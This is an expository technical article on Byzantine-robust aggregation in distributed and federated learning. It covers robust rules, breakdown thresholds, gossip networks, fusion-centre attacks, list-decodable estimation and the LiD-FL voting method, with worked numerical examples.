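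The impossibility proof uses reports that agree exactly. No two reports in the running example are equal, so a finite κ exists for that list, but it is too large to be useful. Either the first two agents or the last two could be the honest ones, so the output must be close to both pairs' means, 10.1 and 20.15. This requires a κ of at least 4,489, which allows the output to be 6.7 away from the honest mean.

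### MultiKrum

Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum, though the 2017 paper that proposed Krum mentioned this extension without analysing it. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) cite several experiments in which averaging more reports improved robustness and sped up training. They also offer what they call the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

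They start by tidying up the criterion. A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for κ = 5 is also (f, κ)-robust for κ = 50, so "the κ of a rule" is ambiguous. They define κ* as the smallest value that works, which is the largest ratio of squared error to average squared spread over all possible reports and all possible honest sets. For MultiKrum with m reports and f < n/2, they prove

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · min{ (√2 + 1)², (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)² }.

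The first term in the braces is about 5.8 and applies to plain Krum, where m = 1. The second term falls as m grows, so m = n − f has the best bound among the choices the theorem covers.

With 100 agents, 10 of them compromised, κ* lies between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with m = 90, and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. These ranges are consistent with MultiKrum being safer in the worst case, but they overlap, so they don't prove it for this setting. The trimmed mean has a κ* of at most 0.84 here. Worst-case theory therefore gives no particular reason to prefer MultiKrum to the trimmed mean, and MultiKrum's popularity must be due to how it performs against the attacks people try in practice.

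The claim to be first also needs a qualification, because *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a bound for a slightly adapted MultiKrum whenever f < n/2. That bound measures error against the largest distance between two honest reports instead of their average spread. The largest squared distance can't exceed 2(n − f) times the average squared spread, so the older result already implies a finite κ*, though it may grow with the number of agents. The 2026 result improves on this with a bound that depends only on the share of compromised agents when m is a fixed share of n. The new bound still has n − 2f in the denominator, so it gives no guarantee when a majority of agents are compromised.

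### When honest agents disagree

Suppose one of 1,001 agents is compromised. Of the honest agents, 500 report −1 and 500 report 1, so the honest mean is 0. If the compromised agent reports 1, the median becomes 1, which is one standard deviation of the honest reports away from their mean. Krum also returns 1, because a report of 1 has one more identical neighbour than a report of −1. The trimmed mean with b = 1 gives about 0.001.

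With this construction, Allouah and colleagues show that κ is at least 1/3 for Krum and for both medians, however small the compromised share. The trimmed mean does better because its κ shrinks roughly in proportion to f/n. The median still has a breakdown point of about one half, but it estimates the mean poorly when the honest agents fall into two camps and a single vote can decide between them.

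Honest agents differ in practice because phones hold different people's messages and hospitals treat different patients, but much of the early theory assumed that all honest agents draw their data from the same source. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that the damage to the trimmed mean shrinks with the square root of the number of data points per agent, and that the median does nearly as well under weaker assumptions. Both results rely on a shared source, so that more data brings honest agents' gradients together. If the sources differ, more data makes each gradient reflect its own source more accurately but doesn't remove the differences between them. A compromised agent can then hide by sending what an honest agent with unusual data might have sent.

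This limits how far training can reduce the error. Let G² be an upper bound on the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule can, after T steps, find parameters where the squared length of the honest mean gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. The 4κG² term remains however long training runs. If G is zero, the bound shrinks to zero with more training, even for a rule with a large κ.

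The paper's remedy is *nearest-neighbour mixing*. Before applying any rule, the server replaces each report with the average of its n − f nearest reports, itself included. This evens out the honest reports and lowers a rule's κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which is small when few agents are compromised. Like the rules themselves, mixing needs an honest majority. In the five-agent example with f = 2, both honest reports become 13.4, because the three nearest reports to each must include 20.0, and all three compromised reports become 20.1.

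So far the differences have made the answer less accurate without changing the ceiling of one half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that they can lower the ceiling too. They point out that a fixed bound G² fails even for simple regression. In their example two honest workers fit one parameter θ by least squares. One worker's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. The average squared distance from their mean is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed bound once θ is large enough. So they let the permitted spread grow with the mean gradient:

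(average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean) ≤ G² + B² · ‖mean honest gradient‖².

The two-worker example satisfies this with G = 0 and B = 1. They prove that for any G above zero, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error over all problems of this kind unless f/n < 1/(2 + B²). This limit is the familiar one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1, and one fifth for B² = 3.

An example with nine workers shows why. Three report losses that strongly favor parameters near 0, three report losses that favor parameters near a distant point z just as strongly, and three report losses that barely depend on the parameters. The server knows that three workers are compromised. If they are the three favoring z, the best parameters for the six honest workers are at 0. If they are the three favoring 0, the best parameters are close to z. The server receives the same nine reports in both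 cases, so it can't tell which answer is right. The honest workers are a two-thirds majority, but half of them barely affect where the honest optimum lies, so the attacker only has to match the other three.

The formula follows from the same setup. Suppose f of the n − f honest workers have gradient g and the rest have gradient 0. The average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean is then (n − 2f)/f times the squared mean, so B² = (n − 2f)/f. Solving for f/n gives 1/(2 + B²).

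Below the ceiling, the theorem gives a minimum for the error. The honest workers' average loss must exceed its lowest possible value by at least

(1/8μ) · f · G² / (n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ measures how sharply the honest loss curves around its minimum. With ten workers, three of them compromised, going from B = 0 to B = 1 reduces n − (2 + B²)f from 4 to 1, so the minimum error quadruples.

B can be large for ordinary problems. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that one can always take B² = 2r − 1, where r is the ratio between the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss and the smallest curvature of their average loss. A ratio of 10 gives B² = 19, and a guarantee based on that B alone holds only if fewer than 1 in 21 workers are compromised. A particular problem may well allow a smaller B. In one of their experiments, seven honest workers held one data point each and three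 others were compromised. Gradient descent with mixing and a trimmed mean still learned the regression under four well-known attacks. The theorem covers the worst possible attack, and these four were evidently weaker.

### Guessing f

Krum, MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and nearest-neighbour mixing all need a guess f̂ for the number f of compromised agents. Chen and colleagues' warning about guessing too low applies to the trimmed mean, but not to every rule. The two medians do not use f̂ and keep their guarantees for any f below n/2.

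The drawback is that they do worse when few agents are compromised. If none of 100 agents is compromised, the lower bound f̂/(n − f − f̂) on κ is 0.11 for f̂ = 10 and 0.96 for f̂ = 49. The coordinate-wise median also has κ = 0.96 in this case, because it is a trimmed mean with the maximum f̂, which trims everything except the middle.

Chen and colleagues also show that the lower bound has the right form, since Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing achieves a κ of at most 84 times that value. The factor of 84 is too large to help in choosing a setting, but the result does establish that no rule can entirely avoid the penalty for caution. They prove a matching result for the error of the trained model.

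When most of the n agents are compromised, the server's estimate f̂ of the number compromised is too low if it is below n/2, and no rule can have a guarantee if it is n/2 or more. Tuning f̂ therefore doesn't help an engineer who suspects a compromised majority.

### Agents that talk only to their neighbours

Without a server the limits are lower. In a *gossip* algorithm each agent holds a vector, sends it to its neighbours in a network, and moves its own vector part of the way towards theirs:

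x_i ← x_i − η · Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j),

where w_ij is the weight of the link between agents i and j, and η is a step size. If all agents are honest, repeating this brings everyone to the average of the starting vectors. A single compromised neighbour can send an agent to any value it likes, just as a single report can with an ordinary mean, and the agent then passes the error on.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) replaces the sum of the differences x_i − x_j with a robust one. Each agent shortens the longest differences to a common length before adding them. The method counts as robust if a round of communication strictly reduces the honest agents' average squared distance from their original mean.

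How many compromised agents such a method can tolerate depends on the network. Let b be the largest total weight of links from compromised neighbours to any one honest agent. Let μ₂ be the *algebraic connectivity* of the network among the honest agents, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix built from the link weights. μ₂ is small if this network nearly splits into two parts. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no guarantee stated in terms of b and μ₂ can hold unless 2b < μ₂.

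If all agents are connected with links of weight 1, then μ₂ equals the number of honest agents and b the number of compromised ones. The honest agents must outnumber the compromised ones by more than two to one, so fewer than a third of all agents may be compromised. Lamport and colleagues found the same limit for generals who exchange unsigned messages, and here too a compromised agent can send different values to different neighbours. The practical rule needs 4b < μ₂, which allows fewer than one fifth. Gaucher and colleagues calculate that an earlier method from 2023 could tolerate only a compromised share of about 1/(9√h), where h is the number of honest agents, or roughly 1% when h is 100. In a fully connected group of five, the theoretical limit allows one compromised agent, but the practical rule is not guaranteed to tolerate any.

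Sparse networks do much worse. A ring of ten honest agents with links of weight 1 has μ₂ ≈ 0.38, so a single compromised neighbour (b = 1) violates the condition. By the theorem, each algorithm fails on at least one network with these values of b and μ₂, though not necessarily on all of them. Gaucher and colleagues note that a different measure of the network might allow more compromised agents in particular cases.

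Each time the agents repeat the exchange, the honest ones move closer together, but the attacker can also push their average a little further from where it started. After many rounds, they can agree almost perfectly on a value that is further from the original mean than their starting vectors were on average. An attacker can also try to prevent agreement. Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that finds the two parts of the network that are most weakly connected and pushes them apart. When they trained models to recognise handwritten digits on a sparse network, this attack disrupted three existing defences more than two earlier attacks did, but their own rule held up well.

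## Why reports alone cannot show who is honest

If a server receives the reports 10.0, 10.2, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 from agents 1–5, two explanations are possible. In the first, the true value is near 10, agents 1 and 2 are honest, and agents 3–5 are compromised and invented their reports. In the second, the true value is near 20 and the roles are reversed. A rule that uses only these five numbers must give the same answer in both cases, so any agent it labels honest is compromised in one of them.

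### The argument

The general argument has four premises.

1. The server sees only the reports.
2. Compromised agents can report what honest agents would report if the truth were different.
3. Before the reports arrive, more than one truth is possible.
4. Nothing else ties an agent to honesty, so any group of up to f agents could be the compromised one.

If f is at least n/2, one can split the agents into two groups, P and Q, with at most f agents in each. Suppose the truth is either a or b. In the first case, the agents in P are honest and those in Q report as if the truth were b. In the second, the agents in Q are honest and those in P report as if the truth were a. The server receives the same reports in both cases, and no agent is honest in both, so no rule can name even one honest agent without risking a mistake. Choosing at random doesn't help much. A rule that picks an agent from P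 with probability p, and otherwise from Q, is right with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so in the worse case it is right at most half the time.

This argument applies to any rule, whereas the proof of the breakdown ceiling used a similar pair of explanations but covered only rules whose output shifts with the data.

If f is below n/2, two groups of at most f agents cannot cover everyone, so the argument fails. Compromised agents can still pass for honest ones. But if honest agents report the exact truth, any value that more than half the agents report must be correct, because at least one of those agents is honest.

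This conclusion concerns the worst case, and a server may still have prior information that favors one group. If its prior odds are ten to one that an attacker compromised agents 1 and 2 rather than agents 3–5, it can reasonably trust the larger group. But if both explanations would produce the list of reports with equal probability, the odds are still ten to one after the server sees the reports.

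### Four attempts to escape

Suppose the server knows that exactly three of the five agents are compromised. It still can't tell whether 10 is the right value. Agents 3–5 can't all be honest, but two of them could be, with the third a compromised agent copying them. The honest pair could be 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 3 and 5, or 4 and 5, and no agent belongs to all four pairs. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015) use a general form of this construction in *Corruption Detection on Networks*. They divide the agents into two equal groups and a remainder, and either of the equal groups could be the honest one with everyone else compromised. This works whenever no more than half the agents are honest, so knowing the exact count only changes how the attacker must arrange the reports.

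A server might instead always trust the smaller cluster, on the assumption that most agents are compromised. An attacker who knows this can make one compromised agent report a value close to the honest pair's, so that the five reports become 10.0, 10.2, 10.1, 20.1 and 20.2. The smaller cluster then contains only compromised agents, and its mean is 20.15. The rule also makes the server easier to fool when most agents are honest, since a single compromised agent among five can form the smaller cluster by itself.

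Collecting reports over many rounds exposes crude attacks, but not a group of compromised agents that all report the same plausible false history. Suppose sensors check for fire every minute in a place where fires burn 1% of the time. Compromised sensors that simply reversed their readings would report fire about 99% of the time, and a server programmed with the frequency of fires would soon detect them. A better attack is for every compromised sensor to report from the same invented timetable of fires, with the right frequency and ordinary errors added. The server then receives two sets of reports, each consistent within itself, that describe different histories, and either history could be the real one. The compromised sensors don't need to communicate after the break-in, because a shared random seed lets each of them generate the same timetable.

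Long observation can expose a clumsy attacker. If the compromised sensors replayed their own readings from the day before, the server would notice that the other group always reported the same fires exactly a day earlier. Nobody can foresee accidental fires that well, so the earlier group must be the honest one. This doesn't work against an attacker who can imitate a whole history. Eventually learning where fires had occurred would also help the server, but then it would no longer be relying on reports alone.

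The server also cannot count on honest agents' reports looking different from compromised ones. If the thermometers normally err by about 0.1 and agents 3–5 all report exactly 20.000, the server has good reason to suspect them. The attacker can avoid this suspicion by having each compromised agent add 10 to its real reading. Readings of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 become 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2, which preserves the natural errors. If the errors normally grow with temperature, the attacker must also enlarge them, which is easy to do.

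### Components that test each other

So far the honest agents have only measured something, but agents could also test each other. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1967), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied computer systems whose units do this. A working unit always gives the correct result of a test, and a faulty unit may give any result. To identify every faulty unit when there may be up to t of them, the system needs n ≥ 2t + 1 units, so most units must be working, and at least t others must test each unit. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that these conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other, and found the exact conditions for the general case.

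The threshold is still one half, even though a working agent, unlike the thermometers in the example, can recognise a faulty one perfectly. If agents 1 and 2 pass each other and fail agents 3–5, while agents 3–5 pass each other and fail agents 1 and 2, either group could be the working one.

A puzzle that Alon and colleagues trace to this research shows how much difference one extra working unit makes. A factory has 100 machines that can test one another, and exactly 51 work. If every machine tests every other, each working machine receives at least 50 passes, one from each of the other working machines. A faulty machine receives at most 48, because only other faulty machines will pass it. These 9,900 tests therefore identify which machines work and which are faulty.

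Fewer than 200 tests are enough. The first machine starts a stack, and the machine on top of the stack tests each new machine. If the new machine passes, it goes on top. If it fails, it and its tester are both discarded. Whenever the stack is empty, the next machine starts it again. Every discarded pair contains at least one faulty machine, so working machines remain a majority of those left on the stack. Each machine on the stack has passed the one above it, so everything above a working machine must also work, including the top one. Finding that machine takes at most 99 tests, and it can then test the other 99. The method fails with 50 working machines, because the faulty ones can pass each other and fail the rest, so the two halves give symmetric results.

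Alon and colleagues study networks of agents, such as banks or government agencies, that inspect only their neighbours. They use the 1967 model, so their threshold of one half does not independently confirm the earlier result. Identifying all 400 corrupt agents among 1,000 would require at least 400 inspectors for each agent, or 400,000 inspections. They show that far fewer can be enough to classify all but a small fraction δ of the agents, because the number of neighbours each agent needs then depends only on δ and not on the size of the network. The honest agents need to outnumber the corrupt ones by only one, but the network must be a good *expander*, in which every small group has more neighbours outside it than members.

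One method links two neighbours when each vouches for the other. Everyone in a linked group must be of the same type, because an honest agent never vouches for a corrupt one. If honest agents exceed half by more than δn, one linked group contains more than half of all agents and must be honest. When the margin is smaller, there can be two large groups, and the method for telling them apart may take exponential time.

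On a badly connected network even a large honest majority may not be enough. Suppose 100 agents inspect only one central agent, which inspects all of them. The central agent and one of the others are corrupt, and everyone accuses everyone they inspect. A server that knows there are at least two corrupt agents and an honest majority can convict the centre, but it cannot clear any of the others with certainty. (A random pick among them would be right 99 times in 100, so in practice the standard of certainty is rather strict here.)

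Mutual inspection also gives the attacker a reason to have compromised agents accuse each other. Suppose again that exactly three of five agents are compromised and the server knows it. If agents 3–5 all vouch for each other, they must be either all honest or all compromised. Since only two agents are honest, the server can conclude that all three are compromised. The attacker avoids this by having agents 3 and 4 vouch for each other but accuse agent 5. *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) discusses earlier research which assumed that corrupt agents never accuse one another. That assumption makes identification much easier, but an attacker who wants to keep the server from finding any honest agent has good reason to violate it.

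All these results assume that honest inspectors never make mistakes. Alon and colleagues leave open how well a server can do if each honest inspection is wrong with some small probability.

### Blinding a fusion centre

Sensor research finds a threshold of one half compromised even when the attackers are much weaker. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014) considers sensors that each decide whether a signal is present and send one bit to a fusion centre. A sensor detects a real signal with probability P_d and raises a false alarm with probability P_f. Each compromised sensor acts alone, knowing only its own reading. It changes a 0 to a 1 with probability P_10 and a 1 to a 0 with probability P_01.

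The fusion centre learns something only if it receives ones at different rates with and without a signal. The difference between the two rates is

(P_d − P_f) · [1 − (f/n)(P_10 + P_01)].

It vanishes when (f/n)(P_10 + P_01) = 1. Neither flipping probability can exceed 1, so this requires at least half the sensors to be compromised. If exactly half are, each of them must always reverse its bit. On average, half the bits that arrive are then ones, whether or not there is a signal. The fusion centre is *blind*, meaning that it can do no better than guess from prior information. This is worse than the five-agent example, where the server can at least narrow the value to near 10 or near 20.

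Attackers who control more than half the sensors can make the share of ones uninformative by flipping only some of their bits. Suppose each sensor has a detection probability P_d = 0.6 and a false-alarm probability P_f = 0.4, and 80% of sensors are compromised. If the compromised sensors always flipped their bits, 44% of reports would be ones when there is a signal and 56% when there is none. A fusion centre that expected this could treat a lower share of ones as evidence of a signal. If each compromised sensor instead flips its bit with probability 0.625, both rates are 50%. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) also finds that constant flipping is not always the most damaging attack.

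More detailed reports raise the threshold only if attackers scatter their false reports. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) lets each sensor send one of M symbols, and assumes that attackers know neither the true state nor the thresholds that sensors use to choose a symbol. If a compromised sensor replaces its symbol with each of the other M − 1 equally often, all symbols arrive equally often when the compromised share is (M − 1)/M. That share is one half for M = 2, three quarters for M = 4 and fifteen sixteenths for M = 16. Designing for fifteen sixteenths would be a mistake, because half the sensors are again enough to create two equally good explanations if they coordinate their false reports.

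The layout of the network can also lower the number of devices an attacker needs. *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks* (2014) shows that when sensors send their reports through other nodes in a tree, an attacker can blind the fusion centre by compromising half of the nodes in the level nearest to it. If ten relays forward the reports of 500 sensors, the attacker needs to compromise only five relays, or about 1% of all the devices.

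### The viability condition

*Byzantine Distributed Function Computation* (Anilkumar, Sangwan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general theorem about which functions of the agents' observations the server can still compute. Each agent makes an observation in every round. The server has the joint distribution of honest observations and may also have its own observation, Y. Its task is to compute a function g of the true observations. It succeeds if it gets g right in almost all of many rounds, or if it correctly identifies one compromised agent. In the second case, it can remove that agent and start again with n − 1 agents, of which at most f − 1 are compromised.

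An *explanation* is a set of at most f agents who could have produced the reports by altering their own observations while everyone else was honest. The function g is *viable* if it takes the same value under all explanations whenever no agent appears in every one of them. The value may differ when an agent does appear in every explanation, because that agent must be compromised and the server can safely name it. Anilkumar and colleagues prove that the server can succeed if and only if g is viable. Cai, Deppe and Sangwan (2026) survey such models in *Communication with Adversarial Users* and find the same principle throughout the field: a server can reliably recover only what is the same in every explanation it cannot rule out.

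In the five-agent example, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} are both explanations and share no agent. One gives a value near 20 and the other a value near 10, so the value itself is not viable. Both put it above 5, which may be all someone needs to know. But viability requires such agreement for every set of reports the attacker could arrange, so agreement on this one set does not establish it.

The threshold of one half follows as a special case. Suppose all agents observe the same value exactly and the server observes nothing. If f < n/2, each explanation treats more than half of the agents as honest, so any two explanations have at least one of these agents in common and must agree on the value. If f ≥ n/2, the agents can split into two groups that report different values, and either group could be the honest one.

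The theorem also covers larger f, even f = n, where the server can succeed only because it has its own observation. For example, a single agent that may be compromised could report the temperature to a tenth of a degree to a server whose crude sensor shows only whether water has frozen. The agent can report 20 degrees instead of 10 unnoticed, but if it keeps lying about frost, its reports will stop matching the sensor. The server can therefore recover only whether there was frost. With a noisier sensor, the server would have to compare the reports with the sensor's readings over many rounds, and an attacker who could see those readings could fit false reports to them. Anilkumar and colleagues assume that attackers see only what their own agents observe.

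### Which premise each remedy denies

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, consider two ways to make progress when no more than half of the data are honest: returning a short list of answers or using a small amount of verified data. Using verified data removes one of the argument's four premises, while returning a list keeps all four but settles for a weaker result, that at least one answer on the list is accurate.

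| Remedy | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| Verified data, an observed outcome or the server's own sensor | 1: the server sees only reports |
| Assuming that attackers make random errors, cannot coordinate or never accuse each other | 2: compromised agents can imitate honest ones |
| Knowing enough about the truth to exclude one of the explanations | 3: more than one truth is possible |
| An agent that the server controls, or a justified guarantee that f < n/2 | 4: nothing else ties an agent to honesty |
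| Returning a short list of answers | None |
| Scoring agents on how well their past reports agree | None |

Assumptions about how attackers behave are the riskiest of these remedies, because an attacker who learns of them can usually change tactics. The guarantee that f < n/2 needs justification from outside the reports. Agreement scores fail because the server computes them from the reports, which are identical in both worlds, so each agent receives the same score whether it is honest or compromised.

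## Returning a short list of answers

The server in the five-agent example cannot determine whether the true value is near 10 or near 20, but it can return two answers, 10.1 and 20.1. This is called *list-decodable estimation*. Charikar and colleagues call a problem (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return a list of at most m answers, at least one of which has an error of at most ε.

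The idea comes from error-correcting codes, where a decoder that cannot recover a single message may still narrow it down to a few. *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions* (Balcan, Blum and Vempala, 2008) applied it to sorting items into groups. Suppose a program must sort documents on baseball, football, artificial intelligence and theoretical computer science into three groups, using only their similarity to one another. Merging the two sports and merging the two computing topics fit the similarities equally well. The program can return both groupings and let the user choose.

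### One answer for each possible honest group

Suppose the server knows that two of the five agents are honest (α = 2/5) and that honest readings differ by at most 0.2. Only four of the ten possible pairs are that close together, one near 10 and three near 20. Their means are 10.1, 20.05, 20.1 and 20.15. If the server returns 10.1 and 20.1, one of these answers is within 0.05 of the honest pair's mean.

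Without the limit on the spread, the agents reporting 10.2 and 20.0 could also be the honest pair, with a mean of 15.1, and two answers would not be enough.

A group must contain at least αn agents to be the honest one, and n agents can form at most 1/α separate groups of that size. If 10 of 100 agents are honest, α is 0.1 and the attacker can arrange the other 90 into nine false groups of ten. The list then needs ten answers. Making more false groups doesn't help the attacker, because some would have fewer than ten members and the server could rule them out.

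The server needs a lower bound on α. If it assumes too high a value, it may throw out the honest group for being too small, while too low a value makes the list longer and the error bound weaker.

Reports may not fall into such neat groups. If they are spread evenly from 10 to 20, many overlapping sets could be the honest one. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) shows that a short list still works. In a simplified version of the argument, the server repeatedly sets aside a tight group of at least αn/2 reports until it can't find another. This gives at most 2/α groups. Fewer than half of the honest reports are left over, since half of them would form another tight group. The rest are in the groups, so at least one group contains at least α/4 of all honest reports. The server returns the mean of each group.

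### How close the best answer is

Compromised agents can report values close to the honest ones or far from them. If agent 3 reports 10.2 instead of 20.0, it joins the honest group but raises the group's mean only from 10.1 to 10.13. If it reports a distant value, it falls into a different group, which may add a wrong answer to the list but doesn't change the right one.

The damage the close reports can do depends on the spread of the honest ones. Suppose the honest reports have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and a group contains a share s of them. If the mean of that share is a distance D from the honest mean, the share contributes at least sD² to the variance. So sD² ≤ σ², and D is at most σ/√s. For s = α/4 this gives 2σ/√α, which is 3.2σ when 40% of agents are honest, 6.3σ when 10% are and 20σ when 1% are. Because the group is tight, its other members can add only an error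 of similar size.

Searching for tight groups by brute force takes exponential time, but Charikar and colleagues found a method that runs in polynomial time. It gives each report its own estimate and requires all the estimates to lie within one small ellipse. Compromised reports can affect the honest estimates only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and any that change it much stand out as outliers, which the method removes. The method returns on the order of 1/α answers, and the best has an error of order σ√(log(2/α)/α).

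This bound does not grow with the number of dimensions d, whereas an honest report with spread σ in every direction is typically about σ√d from the mean, or 1,000σ for a model with a million parameters. But the theorem requires n ≥ d/α reports. For the same model with α = 0.1, that is ten million reports, far more than most federated systems could collect in a round.

If the only assumption is that the honest reports have bounded variance, the server can't do much better. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) gives σ/√α as the best possible order of error for lists whose length is polynomial in 1/α. For Gaussian honest reports with the same spread in every direction, the best possible order is σ√log(1/α). *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) approaches this with an error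 of order α^(−1/(2k)) for σ = 1. A larger k gives a smaller error but requires more data and computing time. Ignoring constants, the error for α = 0.01 is 10 with k = 1 and 3.2 with k = 2, and the best possible is 2.1.

Other researchers worked on speed. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) presents what it calls the first practical algorithm with a proof that covers data with bounded variance. The algorithm's running time grows roughly as n²d/α². *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021) reduced the running time to almost linear.

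All these methods return at least one answer in the right region, but not necessarily an accurate one. They match a group to the honest reports through a small overlap, and a small part of the honest reports can be unrepresentative, as the highest tenth of a set of thermometer readings is. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can contain a much better answer. For Gaussian honest reports with σ = 1, a list of length

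L = exp(C · log²(1/α)/ε²)

is enough for an error of ε, where C is a constant. They also prove that any method needs a list of this form, though possibly with a smaller constant.

The list's length doesn't depend on the dimension, but it grows very fast as ε shrinks. If C were 1 and a quarter of the reports were honest, the list would have about 7 answers for ε = 1, about 2,200 for ε = 0.5 and about 10⁸³ for ε = 0.1. The true constant may differ, so these numbers only illustrate the growth. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when α and ε are fixed, but the number of reports it needs grows exponentially with L, so high accuracy is impractical for now.

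### Choosing with verified data

An obvious objection is that a list doesn't tell anyone what to do. A heating controller can't act on "10.1 or 20.1".

Sometimes it doesn't have to choose. If it only needs to know whether the pipes might freeze, both answers lead to the same action. It could also assume 15.1, which would be off by 5 whichever candidate is right, while picking the wrong candidate would put it off by 10. In most other cases it needs information from outside the list. Balcan and colleagues expected a domain expert, or another part of the system that tests hypotheses, to pick the best answer.

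Charikar and colleagues formalise this as the *semi-verified* model. The server has n untrusted reports, of which a share α are real, and k verified reports known to come from the honest distribution. In the five-agent example, even a trusted thermometer with an error of up to 4 degrees is enough to pick out the answer 10.1, because it shows at most about 14 if the true value is near 10 and at least about 16 if it is near 20.

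Choosing from a list of m answers takes only about log m verified points. Suppose one candidate equals the true mean, every other candidate is at least Δ away from it, and verified points have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each direction. The server averages k verified points and picks the nearest candidate. A given wrong candidate can win only if noise moves the average at least Δ/2 towards it, which has a probability of at most exp(−kΔ²/(8σ²)). The chance that any of the wrong candidates wins is at most m times this. To keep it below δ, the server needs

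k ≥ (8σ²/Δ²) · ln(m/δ).

For Δ = 2σ and a 1% chance of error, this gives 14 verified points for ten candidates and 24 for a thousand. Candidates closer together are harder to tell apart, but confusing them does less harm.

A method that learns the answer from k verified points can also produce a list when the server has no verified points. The server draws k untrusted reports at random, runs the method as if they were verified, adds the answer to the list, and repeats. All k reports are honest with a probability of about α^k, so about (1/α)^k draws are likely to include at least one entirely honest set. With α = 0.1 and k = 2, the probability of getting such a set is 63% with 100 draws and above 99% with 500. With k = 10 the server would need about ten billion draws, so this is practical only when the method needs very few points.

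The semi-verified model answers the objection well when verified data are scarce and the problem has many dimensions. The average of k verified vectors in d dimensions has an error of about σ√(d/k), so in 10,000 dimensions the server would need about 1,100 verified vectors to reduce the error to 3σ. The number needed to choose from a list does not grow with d, because only the noise along the lines between candidates matters. Charikar and colleagues show that, for some problems, a single verified point is enough once the untrusted data have narrowed down the possible parameters.

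For a single number the advantage is much smaller. A server with ten good verified readings could average them, get an error of about 0.3σ and ignore the agents. The reply also holds only if the verified data represent what the server wants to learn and the attacker can't alter them.

Some experimental evidence supports using small verified sets. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) reports that a relatively small clean dataset protected learning even when more than half of the data were corrupted or uninformative. It does not establish how the benefit depends on the size of the clean set.

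### A list of models in federated learning

Training creates another difficulty because the server has to combine gradients in every round, and keeping two possible answers each time would leave it with over a thousand models after ten rounds. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the clients vote models off the list.

The server keeps q models. In each round it does the following:

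1. It picks one model and one client at random and sends the model to the client.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns the update.
3. The server adds the updated model to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
4. Every client votes for one model. Honest clients vote for the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

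A model with more than n/(q + 1) votes cannot come last, because if it did, the votes would add up to more than n. So if all honest clients vote for the best model, it stays on the list whenever α > 1/(q + 1). A list of ⌊1/α⌋ models is long enough, which is two models for α = 0.4 and five for α = 0.2.

The experiments used 35 clients. With 14 honest clients and three models on the ballot, the best model is safe if it gets 12 votes, so up to two honest clients can make a mistake. With seven honest clients and six models, it needs six votes, so only one honest client can make a mistake.

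The main test used logistic regression, a simple model, to classify handwritten characters into 62 classes. *LiD-FL* (2024), the longer version of the paper, gives results for three shares of compromised clients. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across six attacks.

| Method | 40% compromised | 60% compromised | 80% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiD-FL | 57% | 55% | 49% |
| Mean of updates with capped length | 24% | 1% | 1% |
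| Coordinate-wise median | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| Geometric median | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Plain mean | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The standard rules already did badly with 40% of clients compromised, when honest clients were still a majority. However, when 60% of clients were compromised and sent random noise instead of a coordinated attack, LiD-FL reached 55% accuracy, compared with 62% for the plain mean. Random updates largely cancel out in an average, whereas LiD-FL uses only one client's update per round.

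On the same images, with a neural network and 60% of clients compromised, LiD-FL's lowest accuracy was 71% when the compromised clients all voted for the worst model, and 60% when they voted at random among all models except the best. This difference is consistent with how the votes are counted. Putting every compromised vote on one bad model leaves few votes for the others, so one of them usually comes last. Spreading the votes makes it easier to push out the best model if some honest clients misjudge it.

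These figures are for the best model on the final list. The experimenters identified that model by testing every model on all clients' test data. In actual use, each client would pick a model using its own data, which is reasonable because an honest client can trust that data. But this would not identify the good model for the server.

Liu and colleagues also prove that one model on the list approaches the best possible one. The proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution, that the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and that honest clients can estimate the loss accurately. The proof also allows a small chance of a failed vote in each round. In the experiments on handwritten characters, with 35 clients and 1,500 rounds, these chances add up to more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about those results.

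The assumption about the data is probably the hardest to meet. If honest clients have different data, they may prefer different models and split their votes, but a minority needs to vote together. Liu and colleagues leave the case of differing data to future work.
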